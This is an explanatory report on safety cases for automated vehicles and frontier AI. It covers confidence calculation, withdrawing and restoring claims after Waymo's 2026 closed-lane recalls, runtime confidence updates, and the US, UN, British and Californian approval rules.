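| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttles hit a person, vehicle or object less than once per 100,000 km |
| Version | Software 4.2, with the sensors and tyres in use since March |
| ODD | The campus loop without the east ramp, at up to 30 km/h, with no ice or fallen leaves |
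| Assumptions | Tyre grip minus any downhill gradient is at least 0.36; the nightly photographs reveal any contact that leaves a mark |
| Evidence | All 300,000 km that version 4.2 drove on the loop from March to August, with no contacts; brake tests; the photographs |
| Confidence | 99.9% if H₁ or H₂ is true; at least 95% overall if the catch-all deserved less than 2.6% before the driving |
| Accepted doubts | Contacts too soft to leave a mark; other doubts that nobody has listed |
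| Ends on | 30 September, or earlier if: the software, sensors, tyres or route change; a shuttle hits anything; grip minus gradient falls below 0.36; a near miss occurs that no listed assumption explains; or the last outside search for defeaters is more than three months old |

Some of these events would not prove the claim false. If the shuttles had hit something once in the 300,000 km, confidence would still be 97% given H₁ or H₂. But the largest catch-all compatible with 95% confidence would fall from 2.6% to about 0.4%, and few teams could defend a figure that small for a busy campus. If the operator agrees in advance to withdraw the claim after a first contact, it avoids having to argue about it afterwards, when it would have a strong interest in the answer.

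### A safety case for a frontier AI model

The same approach can apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. The top claim, that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", rested on two others. The first was that the model, even without safeguards, would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks. The second was that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

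Barrett and colleagues calculated the confidence for a small part of the argument with seven components. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Adding up the doubts about each component, instead of multiplying the confidences, gave almost the same answer. The requirement becomes stricter as a case grows. With 132 independent items of evidence, the number in Diemert and Weber's model, each item would need about 99.96% confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such figures for judgements about what attackers will do. They note that several independent arguments for the same claim might reduce the requirement.

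Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more repeatable way to obtain the probabilities. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and then revise them after seeing one another's answers. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models. This makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect, but models with similar training may overlook the same things, and agreement between them would then be weak evidence. To find defeaters, the researchers recommend using people from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws in its reasoning. They suggest that developers prioritize defeaters by how much each could reduce confidence or damage the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

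Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to justify, but thought that producing them could improve the safety case. They also discussed weakening the claim. Nobody can say with much confidence that "the model poses no cyber risk", but a developer might defend a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability that misuse will cause more than a stated amount of damage.

A claim that a model cannot do something is especially likely to need withdrawing. Lee and colleagues explain that developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and that the risk can change with further training, the software around the model, or the way people prompt it. "The model cannot do this" often means that the testers did not get it to do so. The claim should therefore name the model version, the tools it had, and the testers' methods and effort. It should expire when the model gets new tools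 or further training, or when anyone finds a better way to draw out its abilities.

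## Revise, restrict or withdraw the claim

Conditions for withdrawing a claim protect people only if the operator notices when one occurs and acts on it. Suppose that on 12 September one of the hospital shuttles brakes hard outside the kitchens, and its log records a tyre grip of 0.31 on level ground. The shuttle hits nothing, but the operator had agreed to withdraw its safety claim if grip minus gradient fell below 0.36. The operator now has seven steps to take. The table continues this invented example.

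| Step | What happens at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Notice the event | The fleet team finds the reading in the brake log that evening |
| Find the assumption it contradicts | Grip was supposed to be at least 0.36 everywhere; at 0.31, stopping from 30 km/h takes 11.4 metres instead of 10 |
| Restrict operation | Every shuttle slows to 20 km/h, at which it can stop within 10 metres even if grip is only 0.16 |
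| Update confidence | The team withdraws the claim for 30 km/h and checks older logs for low readings that nobody noticed |
| Repair | Engineers trace the slippery patch to leaking bins of cooking oil, and the hospital moves the bins |
| Argue the case again | The team adds a weekly grip survey of the whole loop and asks an outsider to look for new defeaters |
| Resume | The shuttles return to 30 km/h under a new claim with a new end date |

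At the second step, the team only has to learn enough to decide what to restrict. It slowed the shuttles before anyone had found the oil. If it had waited to find the cause, the shuttles would have kept driving at a speed the guarantee no longer covered. Moving the bins deals with the source of the oil, which scrubbing one patch of road would not have done. Only the survey would reveal a different source, such as diesel from a delivery van.

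When an event contradicts none of the specific assumptions, the entry that has failed is the closed-world assumption that the list is complete. Because the team doesn't know how far such a problem extends, it should restrict operation more widely than it would for a fault it understands, and relax the restriction as it learns more.

### Safety performance indicators and dynamic safety cases

The grip reading is a safety performance indicator, the kind of measurement UL 4600 relies on after release. A breach of such an indicator means that somebody has to change the claim, whereas an ordinary performance measure, such as average journey time, can rise or fall without contradicting it.

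*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) separates leading indicators from lagging ones. A leading indicator gives early warning, as low grip does for the shuttles, but the developer has to show that it is connected with harm. A lagging indicator counts outcomes, such as contacts per 100,000 km. It is hard to dispute but arrives late, sometimes after an injury. Some indicators produce a steady stream of data, and others need attention only at scheduled reviews or at events such as a software release.

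A dynamic safety case is one that the operator keeps revising from such data. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the idea in 2015. They wanted developers to identify the sources of uncertainty in an argument, analyse operating data, and update their confidence in the claims that the data affect. According to Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, later researchers developed parts of this proposal. For example, Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy decide what to monitor by listing possible challenges to each claim, called defeaters, and working out what evidence for each one would look like in operation.

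A fleet manager using a dynamic safety case needs to know within minutes when an indicator has crossed its threshold. An auditor would probably learn more from a periodic record of each breach, the claim it affected and what the operator did about it.

### Updating belief, disbelief and uncertainty

If an indicator can only refute a claim or leave it alone, months of good results have no effect on confidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use subjective logic to let confidence move in both directions. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. Belief is the share of the evidence in favour, disbelief is the share against, and uncertainty is what remains uncommitted because there is too little evidence. With r successes and s failures,

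belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

The uncertainty formula is the one from CUBICS, and W is again usually 2.

The researchers tried the method on traffic cone detection software, which is part of a function for recognising highway construction sites. In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. The formulas give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then raised the uncertainty by hand because the counts do not reflect doubts about the quality of the test data.

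They ran the detector in a driving simulator, with a safety performance indicator attached to the claim about its accuracy. If the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance, that frame counted as a violation. Each block of ten frames produced a new opinion about the indicator, which updated the opinion about the claim:

new opinion = (not indicator) ⊠ (old opinion ⊕ indicator)

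The sign ⊕ stands for cumulative fusion, which adds the successes and failures behind the two opinions. The sign ⊠ stands for a refuting challenge, which moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

In an example with invented figures, the claim starts with 90 successes and 8 failures, and the next ten frames contain three violations. Suppose the share of belief that moves equals the indicator's disbelief.

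| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim before the update | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Indicator (7 successes, 3 violations) | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Claim after fusion | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Claim after the challenge | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Adding the counts, as an ordinary Bayesian update would, lowers belief only from 0.90 to 0.88. The challenge then cuts that belief by a quarter, to 0.66. The researchers deliberately depart from Bayesian updating because a violation calls for a prompt response, while a quiet period is only weak evidence of safety.

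The simulations showed this pattern. In one scene the detector misjudged several cones, probably because they hid one another, and belief in the claim fell, then slowly recovered. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short drive at night left more uncertainty, as it should with so little data. The researchers graph these changes but do not compare them with an independent measure of risk. The experiment therefore shows that the method behaves as intended, but not that a belief of 0.66 is the right response to three violations.

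Belief may recover too easily. In the invented example, 27 blocks without a violation bring it back to 0.90, which takes 27 seconds at ten frames a second. The method assumes that blocks are independent, although neighbouring blocks show nearly the same scene. The researchers plan to relax this assumption. Their monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so after a car misses most of the cones at a work zone, belief could return to its former level within the next kilometre of empty road.

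The position of every cone is also available in the simulator. A real car's data do not show which cones it missed, so its operator needs another source, such as labels that people add to recorded images or a highway agency's records of lane closures. Both arrive later than the car's own data.

The sudden drop is still useful as an alarm. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest that an operator could step up its response when disbelief passes a set level, and that it could wait until a drop has persisted for a minimum number of observations so that the system does not keep switching back and forth. Waiting is sensible for missed cones, which are common, but an operator should not wait for a second case when a car has driven into a work zone. Because the penalty makes belief lower than the counts justify, the operator should use the plain counts to estimate how often the detector fails.

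### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo went through most of the seven steps more than once in 2026, after its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes. The spring and summer dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describe the filing for a second recall, 26E086, which covers the autumn.

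| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned work zones in Phoenix, one on the first date and five on the second | On 20 April, Waymo begins a review that leads it to restrict freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | On 19 May, Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
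| June | No new entries in the filing | Waymo decides on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, begins updating them on 16 June and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | Waymo updates its software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo pauses freeway rides elsewhere |
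| 19 November | | Waymo files recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, while still working on a final remedy |

By offering driverless freeway rides, Waymo implied that its cars would recognise a closed ramp or lane and stay out of it. The six cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures. Such measures can work well for planned roadworks, which an operator can look up in advance. But an operator that relies on a list of closures assumes that any ramp not on the list is open, which is the closed-world assumption. The measures addressed the kind of closure the cars had missed, which is narrower than Waymo's implied claim about all closures.

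The seven cars in the Bay Area entered by driving between the cones that closed the lane next to them. Waymo's filing lists two possible reasons, joined by "and/or": the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. These problems need different repairs, because better recognition would not help a car that detects the cones but gives something else higher priority. The second problem resembles the conflict between rules that led to the school-bus recall. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause of the defect blank, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven cars had each problem.

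This time Waymo withdrew the claim altogether. It stopped driverless freeway rides for 37 days, and its committee set the condition that engineers find and address the root causes. The remedy was much broader than the one in April. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them a higher priority and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave its remote assistants more ways to help. Slowing down is a useful second line of defence because it can reduce the harm after a car has entered a zone by mistake, but it works only if the software detects that the car may be in one.

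What Waymo made public about the repair came late. The first version of NHTSA's report, from 17 June, describes the remedy only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". Waymo supplied the details on 2 July, a week after its cars had begun returning to freeways. Neither version includes test results. Waymo may have had good ones, but nobody outside the company could use the filing to judge whether the claim deserved to be restored. (One news report, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), dates the return to late July. Both dates could be right if service came back gradually.)

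The two filings list no entries between the return to freeways and 1 October. That is not evidence that there were none, since a recall report covers the events behind a particular decision. The rate is also unknown, because Waymo's filings do not give the number of closures that its cars passed correctly.

The eight events from October onwards contradicted the restored claim. In its new filing, quoted by Wilkins, Waymo attributes the problem to the software "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This closely matches half of the June explanation. Either the June repair had not fixed recognition in general, or later changes or new kinds of closure had brought the problem back. The new filing also covers the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

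On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Eight events in 37 days is about one every four and a half days, so by the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an event, with the same amount of freeway driving, to be 95% confident that the update had helped at all. If the eight events had come from only four closures, with two cars entering each, it would have needed about 28 days. Three more cars entered closed lanes three days after the update.

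The accounts disagree about some of these dates. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports, citing the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The last three entries in Waymo's filing are from 9 November. If these are the three cars that the DMV dates to 5 November, one of the dates is wrong. The order matters because only an entry after the 6 November update is evidence against that update.

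The DMV concluded that Waymo's freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety". To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (ODD). This condition is better than requiring proof that the cars can now handle the closure on Route 101, because it covers the whole claim. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can continue to collect evidence.

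Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply. This was right if the same software is used there, because a restriction should cover every place that depends on the failed assumption.

Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". The two filings list 24 events, and the company gives more than half a million rides a week, so the events are rare per ride. But most rides never pass a closed freeway lane, so the relevant figure is the share of closures that the cars handle wrongly, weighted by the danger to road workers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the autumn, so an operator that monitored only collisions would have missed them.

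### A restriction on the same day

Waymo acted faster after 20 April 2026, when one of its cars, with no one inside, came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The sensors had provided the necessary information, but the software responded to it wrongly.

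On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict the conditions in which all 3,791 affected vehicles could operate. It decided on a recall four days later. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

One event was therefore enough to change the ODD of the whole fleet before anyone had repaired the software. In Phoenix, Waymo's committee began its review nine days after the first car entered a freeway work zone, and by then five more cars had done the same. The filing does not give the date when Waymo learned of the first entry, so the delay may have been in noticing it or in acting on it. The first problem calls for a better indicator, and the second for a rule about who can stop the service.

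The flood restriction itself assumes that weather data and maps show where deep water is likely. That seems reasonable for rain, but the restriction would not protect a car from a burst water main on a dry day. The list of assumptions should include the one behind any such restriction, with an observation that would falsify it, such as a car meeting deep water where the controls allowed it to drive.

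### Exposure before the claim changes

The expected number of further events before a restriction takes effect is roughly

events per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to restrict)

The first factor grows with the fleet. Suppose a defect causes one event per million miles. If a fleet drives 100,000 miles a day and its operator takes ten days to respond, the operator can expect one more event in that time, or ten if the fleet is ten times as large. An operator that doubles its fleet has to halve its response time to keep the exposure the same.

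The formula underestimates the danger when many cars meet the same hazard, as in the Bay Area. By the time Waymo's committee met the next day, seven cars had driven into construction. If they arrived some minutes apart, a faster rule might have stopped most of them. For example, when one car enters a closed lane, the system could block that stretch of road for every other car until a person has looked at it. If the alarm were false, the other cars would only have to take a detour.

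Longer restrictions do more harm. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, so stopping the whole service would push some passengers into more dangerous cars. The freeway pause avoided most of this harm because rides continued on surface streets, although some took longer. A developer can prepare by designing several smaller ODDs, each with its own evidence, so that it can withdraw one claim and keep operating under the others.

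### How much old evidence survives a repair

A repair changes the software, so some of the evidence for the old version no longer applies. Recordings of where road crews put cones remain valid because they describe the world. Tests of an unchanged component remain valid if the component still receives the same kind of input. The old version's driving record is harder to carry over because the new version may be worse.

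Subjective logic can express such a doubt. Suppose the old version handled 990 of 1,000 closures correctly, which gives a belief of 0.988 and an uncertainty of 0.002. Counting each old result as half a result would barely change the belief, because 495 successes and 5 failures still give 0.986. But the doubt is whether the old results apply at all. Trust discounting, which Herd, Heinemann and colleagues mention but do not use, can represent this. The developer multiplies belief and disbelief by its confidence that the old results apply, and moves the rest to uncertainty. If it is 90% sure, belief falls to 0.889 and uncertainty rises to 0.102. The developer then needs successful results from the new version to raise belief again.

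Old failures should remain in the evidence longer than old successes, because the new software may not cope where the old software did. A failure identifies a situation that can defeat a system of this kind, and it stays relevant until someone has shown that the repair works there. The developer can replay the sensor recordings from each failure through every later version. This is a good test of whether the software now recognises the cones, but a weaker test of what happens next. Once the new software steers differently, the recording no longer matches what the car's sensors would have recorded, and a simulator has to supply the rest.

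Evidence can also become outdated when the software stays the same. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest raising the uncertainty as time passes without new data. The claim for a detector that passed its last test in June would be weaker by December, when snow may cover the cones.

### How revision goes wrong

A patch can be too narrow. Along with the recall for closed lanes, Waymo filed one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update on 6 November. A narrow repair would make the car remember hand signals. The broader error was apparently to let an instruction lapse when the person who gave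 it disappeared from view, and the Cruise robotaxi made a similar inference about the pedestrian underneath it. A developer who recognises the broader error would also test the car with a road worker behind a lorry and a child behind a parked car.

Before making a repair, engineers should write down the whole class of events it is meant to prevent. Someone else should then choose test cases from that class and keep them secret until the repair is finished. For closed lanes, these might include barrels instead of cones, a gap where a lorry has knocked cones over, and a police car parked across the lane with no cones. If the repair works only on the cases that prompted it, the developer can still use it, but the restriction should stay. Monitoring must also continue after the repair is deployed. In November, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's school-bus repair had failed, since most of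 the violations came after the company said it had deployed the repair.

An indicator may also be unable to register failures. If a car uses its own perception to count the closed lanes it enters, it will miss the entries that matter most, those where it did not recognise the closure. The count can then stay at zero however badly the software performs. Scoring empty frames as successes is a milder form of the same fault. Daniel Ratiu and colleagues, whose work Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe, propose additional indicators that monitor the original ones and act as defeaters when those stop working. A simple version is to insert known failures, such as recordings of the cars in Phoenix, into the data and check that the indicator registers them.

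Finally, a company may move a threshold after an event has crossed it, which can look like a technical detail. In the cone example, three violations in ten frames lowered belief from 0.90 to 0.66. If the developer had judged 100 frames at a time, the same three violations would have been counted alongside 97 successes, and belief would have risen to 0.91. Raising the share of missed cones that counts as a violation from half to 60% could also remove some of the violations.

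Some thresholds are wrong, and a developer who could never change one would keep getting useless alarms. But the new threshold should apply only to future data, and the breach of the old one should still lead to a restriction and a review. The developer should also publish the results of applying both thresholds to the whole record, and leave the decision to someone who is not accountable for the lost rides.

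## Approve a system whose safety claim may change

An operator that withdraws its safety claim often decides when to restore it. In June 2026, for example, Waymo returned to freeways a week before it gave the US regulator the details of its repair. A regulator can instead decide both when to release a system and when to restore the claim, but it then has to judge a system that nobody fully understands yet.

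One option is for the regulator to set a fixed test, such as stopping from 100 km/h within a certain distance, and approve every model that passes. This assumes that the regulator already knows which situations matter, and that the vehicle on the road will behave like the one it tested. Both assumptions are reasonable for brakes, but not for driving software that changes every few weeks. The European Commission kept performance tests in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, but also required safety documentation from the manufacturer because it decided that the systems were too complex for tests alone.

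Another option is to let manufacturers certify their own vehicles and recall them if a defect appears. The regulator then needs to know very little at release, but it relies on the manufacturer knowing enough and on defects becoming visible before they do much harm.

A regulator can also approve a system in stages, starting with a narrow permission and expanding or restricting it as evidence arrives. This requires the least knowledge at release, but each stage must be able to reveal the problems that would matter in the next, and a trial of ten robotaxis cannot reveal how a thousand will behave in a power cut.

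### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu developed the staged approach in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022). They propose that the regulator approve specific combinations of use and context, such as "delivering parcels" in "a suburb with good network coverage". The regulator could then withdraw approval for one combination and leave the others in place.

The developer begins with a model that lists the system's modules, the contexts it should work in, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the environmental variations it should tolerate. Any of these can change at any stage. Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the stages with a delivery drone that must land wherever it loses its network connection and might land in the same place as a delivery robot.

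| Stage | What the testers try to learn | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Early-phase testing, in a laboratory or simulation | Whether the modules work as intended, and what the model needs to include | A simple grid of streets, to find places where the drone gets stuck |
| Transitional testing, under close control | Where the system fails, which testers find out by seeking difficult conditions | An industrial park with little public traffic |
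| Confirmatory testing, in permitted uses and contexts | How reliable the system is, and whether it does what its users want | Supervised deliveries |

A system can return to an earlier stage. If deliveries reveal a problem, the developer may have to go back to the laboratory, and the regulator may remove a context from the approval until the developer has solved the problem.

The main formal tool is a Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves between states partly by choice and partly by chance. In the parametric version, engineers represent unknown probabilities with variables. They write the goal in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. For the drone, the goal is "no crash until the delivery is complete". The program Storm then finds, for each value of the unknown probabilities, the choices most likely to achieve the goal.

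A simpler example, with invented figures and a fixed route, shows how the result can change a permission. The drone passes five junctions. At each one it loses its connection with probability p₁ and lands. In each minute on the ground, the robot reaches the same spot with probability r. If it doesn't, the drone reconnects with probability p₂ and flies on. Then

P(safe delivery) = [1 − p₁ · r / (r + (1 − r) · p₂)]⁵

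Suppose r is 2% and the regulator requires 95% of deliveries to be safe. The designers expect p₂ to be 50%, which would let the drone operate wherever p₁ is below about 26%. Those places include a suburb where the drone loses its connection at 4% of junctions and a city centre where it loses its connection at 15%. Tests in the industrial park then show that p₂ is only 10%. The limit on p₁ falls to about 6%, and the drone may fly only in the suburb until it has a better radio or the city has better coverage.

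In their own example, Bakirtzis and colleagues first assume that the probabilities p₁ and p₂ are equal, and find that the drone will succeed at least about 93% of the time. If testing shows the two differ, the engineers recalculate with two unknowns. Bakirtzis and colleagues also consider a city with rooftops where the drone can land safely. The drone can succeed there whatever p₁ and p₂ are, but it may have to wait so long that its battery becomes a new variable.

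In this model, a "crash" means that the drone and the delivery robot are in the same place, so landing on a child does not count. The 93% is therefore hypothesis-relative, like any figure from a model that may omit something. The advantage of dynamic certification is that it gives testers repeated chances to find such omissions and add what is missing to the model. But the proposal has no general rule for how much evidence a system needs to move to the next stage, and its drone is only a worked example.

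### Self-certification and recall in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a model before sale. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported in May that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) described a review of how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs. Such a review can remove obstacles for a car without a steering wheel, but it does not create a test of how well software drives.

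NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the agency opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and work zones.

A recall works best when there is a specific defect to repair. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car that hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Tiny rounding errors had caused a diagnostic program to falsely detect a mismatch in the car's location data. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code in the three affected vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the remedy.

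Recall works less well for harm that comes from the service as a whole. Each car may be free of defects even when the operator has too few remote assistants to clear its cars from the streets during a power cut. Recall also depends on reports from the road, and NHTSA (2026) has asked to extend its incident reporting programme for three years with lighter requirements.

### The UN regulation

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries, including Japan and those in the European Union, that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for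 adopting all or part of the regulation, and to give the forum a reason if it decides it cannot.

Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object.

A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It submits a safety case, and the authorities audit how it manages safety and check whether its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. UN News (2026) adds that the manufacturer must show that its virtual tests are credible. After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report serious events. Japan's representative explained at a session in March that the rules rely on these measures more than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

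The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" limits what the audit can find. An auditor could now expect a developer to consider an overloaded phone network, because one has already stranded robotaxis. Reports from the road have to reveal the hazards that nobody foresaw. The European Commission has presented research on indicators that might give earlier warning than crash counts. In a set of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is promising for rear-end crashes, but it would not show that a car was blocking a fire engine.

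Mutual recognition also means that a car approved in one country may later drive in another, with different signs, weather and driving habits. At a session in January, Switzerland asked whether a provision on authorities' powers also applied to countries that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. The accepting country will often be the first to see a local assumption fail, so it needs a quick way to alert the granting authority.

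Work on the next version has begun. In October, Britain listed requirements that have no assessment method, and the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The Netherlands suggested auditing how companies manage AI, partly so that updated models would not need a new approval. This would save much work, but Waymo's school-bus defect came from an update, so the audit would have to check how a company looks for conflicts between old functions and new predictions.

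### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, without human monitoring, in specified places and circumstances. Each authorisation makes a named company responsible for how the vehicle drives. Ministers can attach conditions to the authorisation and later vary, suspend or withdraw it.

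The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make roads safer overall. The second aim can cover crashes that a robotaxi causes without touching anyone. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to falsify or withhold safety information, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. Most of the practical detail depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

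### California's graded powers

California comes closest to dynamic certification. Before 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet. In October, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Halving the fleet had roughly halved the exposure to every hazard, but it had not changed the fallback, which could still move a car with a person underneath.

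The DMV announced a new system on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer a commercial service. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy trucks must complete 500,000. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission, which the new rules don't change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

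The mileage requirement can screen out poor systems but cannot show that a system is safe. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a driver would average about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A system ten times as dangerous would still have a 15% chance of finishing without one. Approval therefore has to depend mostly on the safety case, but the company has to submit only a description of it and of the evidence. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV explains that the full evidence may be too technical and voluminous. The DMV can ask for more and consult outside experts, and for a first approval it should do both.

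California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that need a new approval. They include a new area, road type, vehicle model or set of operating hours; the removal of a restriction such as "no fog"; and a top-speed increase of more than 15 mph. For most of these changes, a light vehicle needs at least 25,000 miles of testing in the new conditions.

The approval requirement has two notable gaps. A company can raise its vehicles' top speed from 30 to 45 mph without a new approval, even though this more than doubles their braking distance. New software also needs no approval unless it makes one of the listed changes, so a company could deploy a release like the one that caused Waymo's school-bus defect across its fleet without approval.

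The DMV can narrow a permission by limiting the fleet, area, road types, weather conditions or hours, or by requiring a person in the vehicle. It can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The Associated Press reported that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on this ground in November 2026. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem. The rules do not require an independent test of the repair. A deployment permit also has no end date, so a company never has to renew its case just because the evidence is old.

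Companies now have to report every three months how often their driverless cars got stuck in traffic lanes, including whether several stopped at once. Such reports would have been useful after the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times. One call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message.

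| Rules | Before release | After release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Recall of defective vehicles | In force; guidance on automated driving is voluntary |
| UN Regulation 185 | An authority reviews the safety case and audits the manufacturer | Monitoring and reports of serious events | Objection period ends in January 2027 |
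| Britain | Ministers authorise a vehicle for stated places and circumstances | Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation | Law since 2024; full start planned for late 2027 |
| California | Test miles in stages and a description of the safety case | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | Adopted in April 2026 |

### Who bears the risk of learning

The main objection to staged approval is that it makes pedestrians and other members of the public part of an experiment they haven't agreed to join. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their proposal to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, first for limited uses and then for wider ones, but people in drug trials consent to take part. California requires companies to tell local authorities where and when their cars will operate, but this at most informs residents and doesn't let them refuse.

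The reply is that delaying approval also leads to deaths if the system is safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and those killed by human drivers during a delay are not asked to consent to it either.

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Human drivers in a region have four injury crashes per million miles. A new system will have either one or twelve, and nobody knows which. If it drives 100 million miles a year, it will prevent 300 crashes a year or cause 800 extra. The regulator could insist on a month of limited driving first. If that month would expose a bad system, and its own crashes are few enough to ignore, the delay reduces harm when

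q × 800 × T > (1 − q) × 300 × D

Here q is the probability that the system is bad, D is the delay in years, and T is the time in years that it would take to notice and stop a bad system after full release. For a delay of one month, the limited stage is worthwhile in these cases:

| Probability that the system is bad | The stage reduces harm if a bad system would otherwise run for more than |
|---|---|
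| 10% | 15 weeks |
| 50% | 1.6 weeks |

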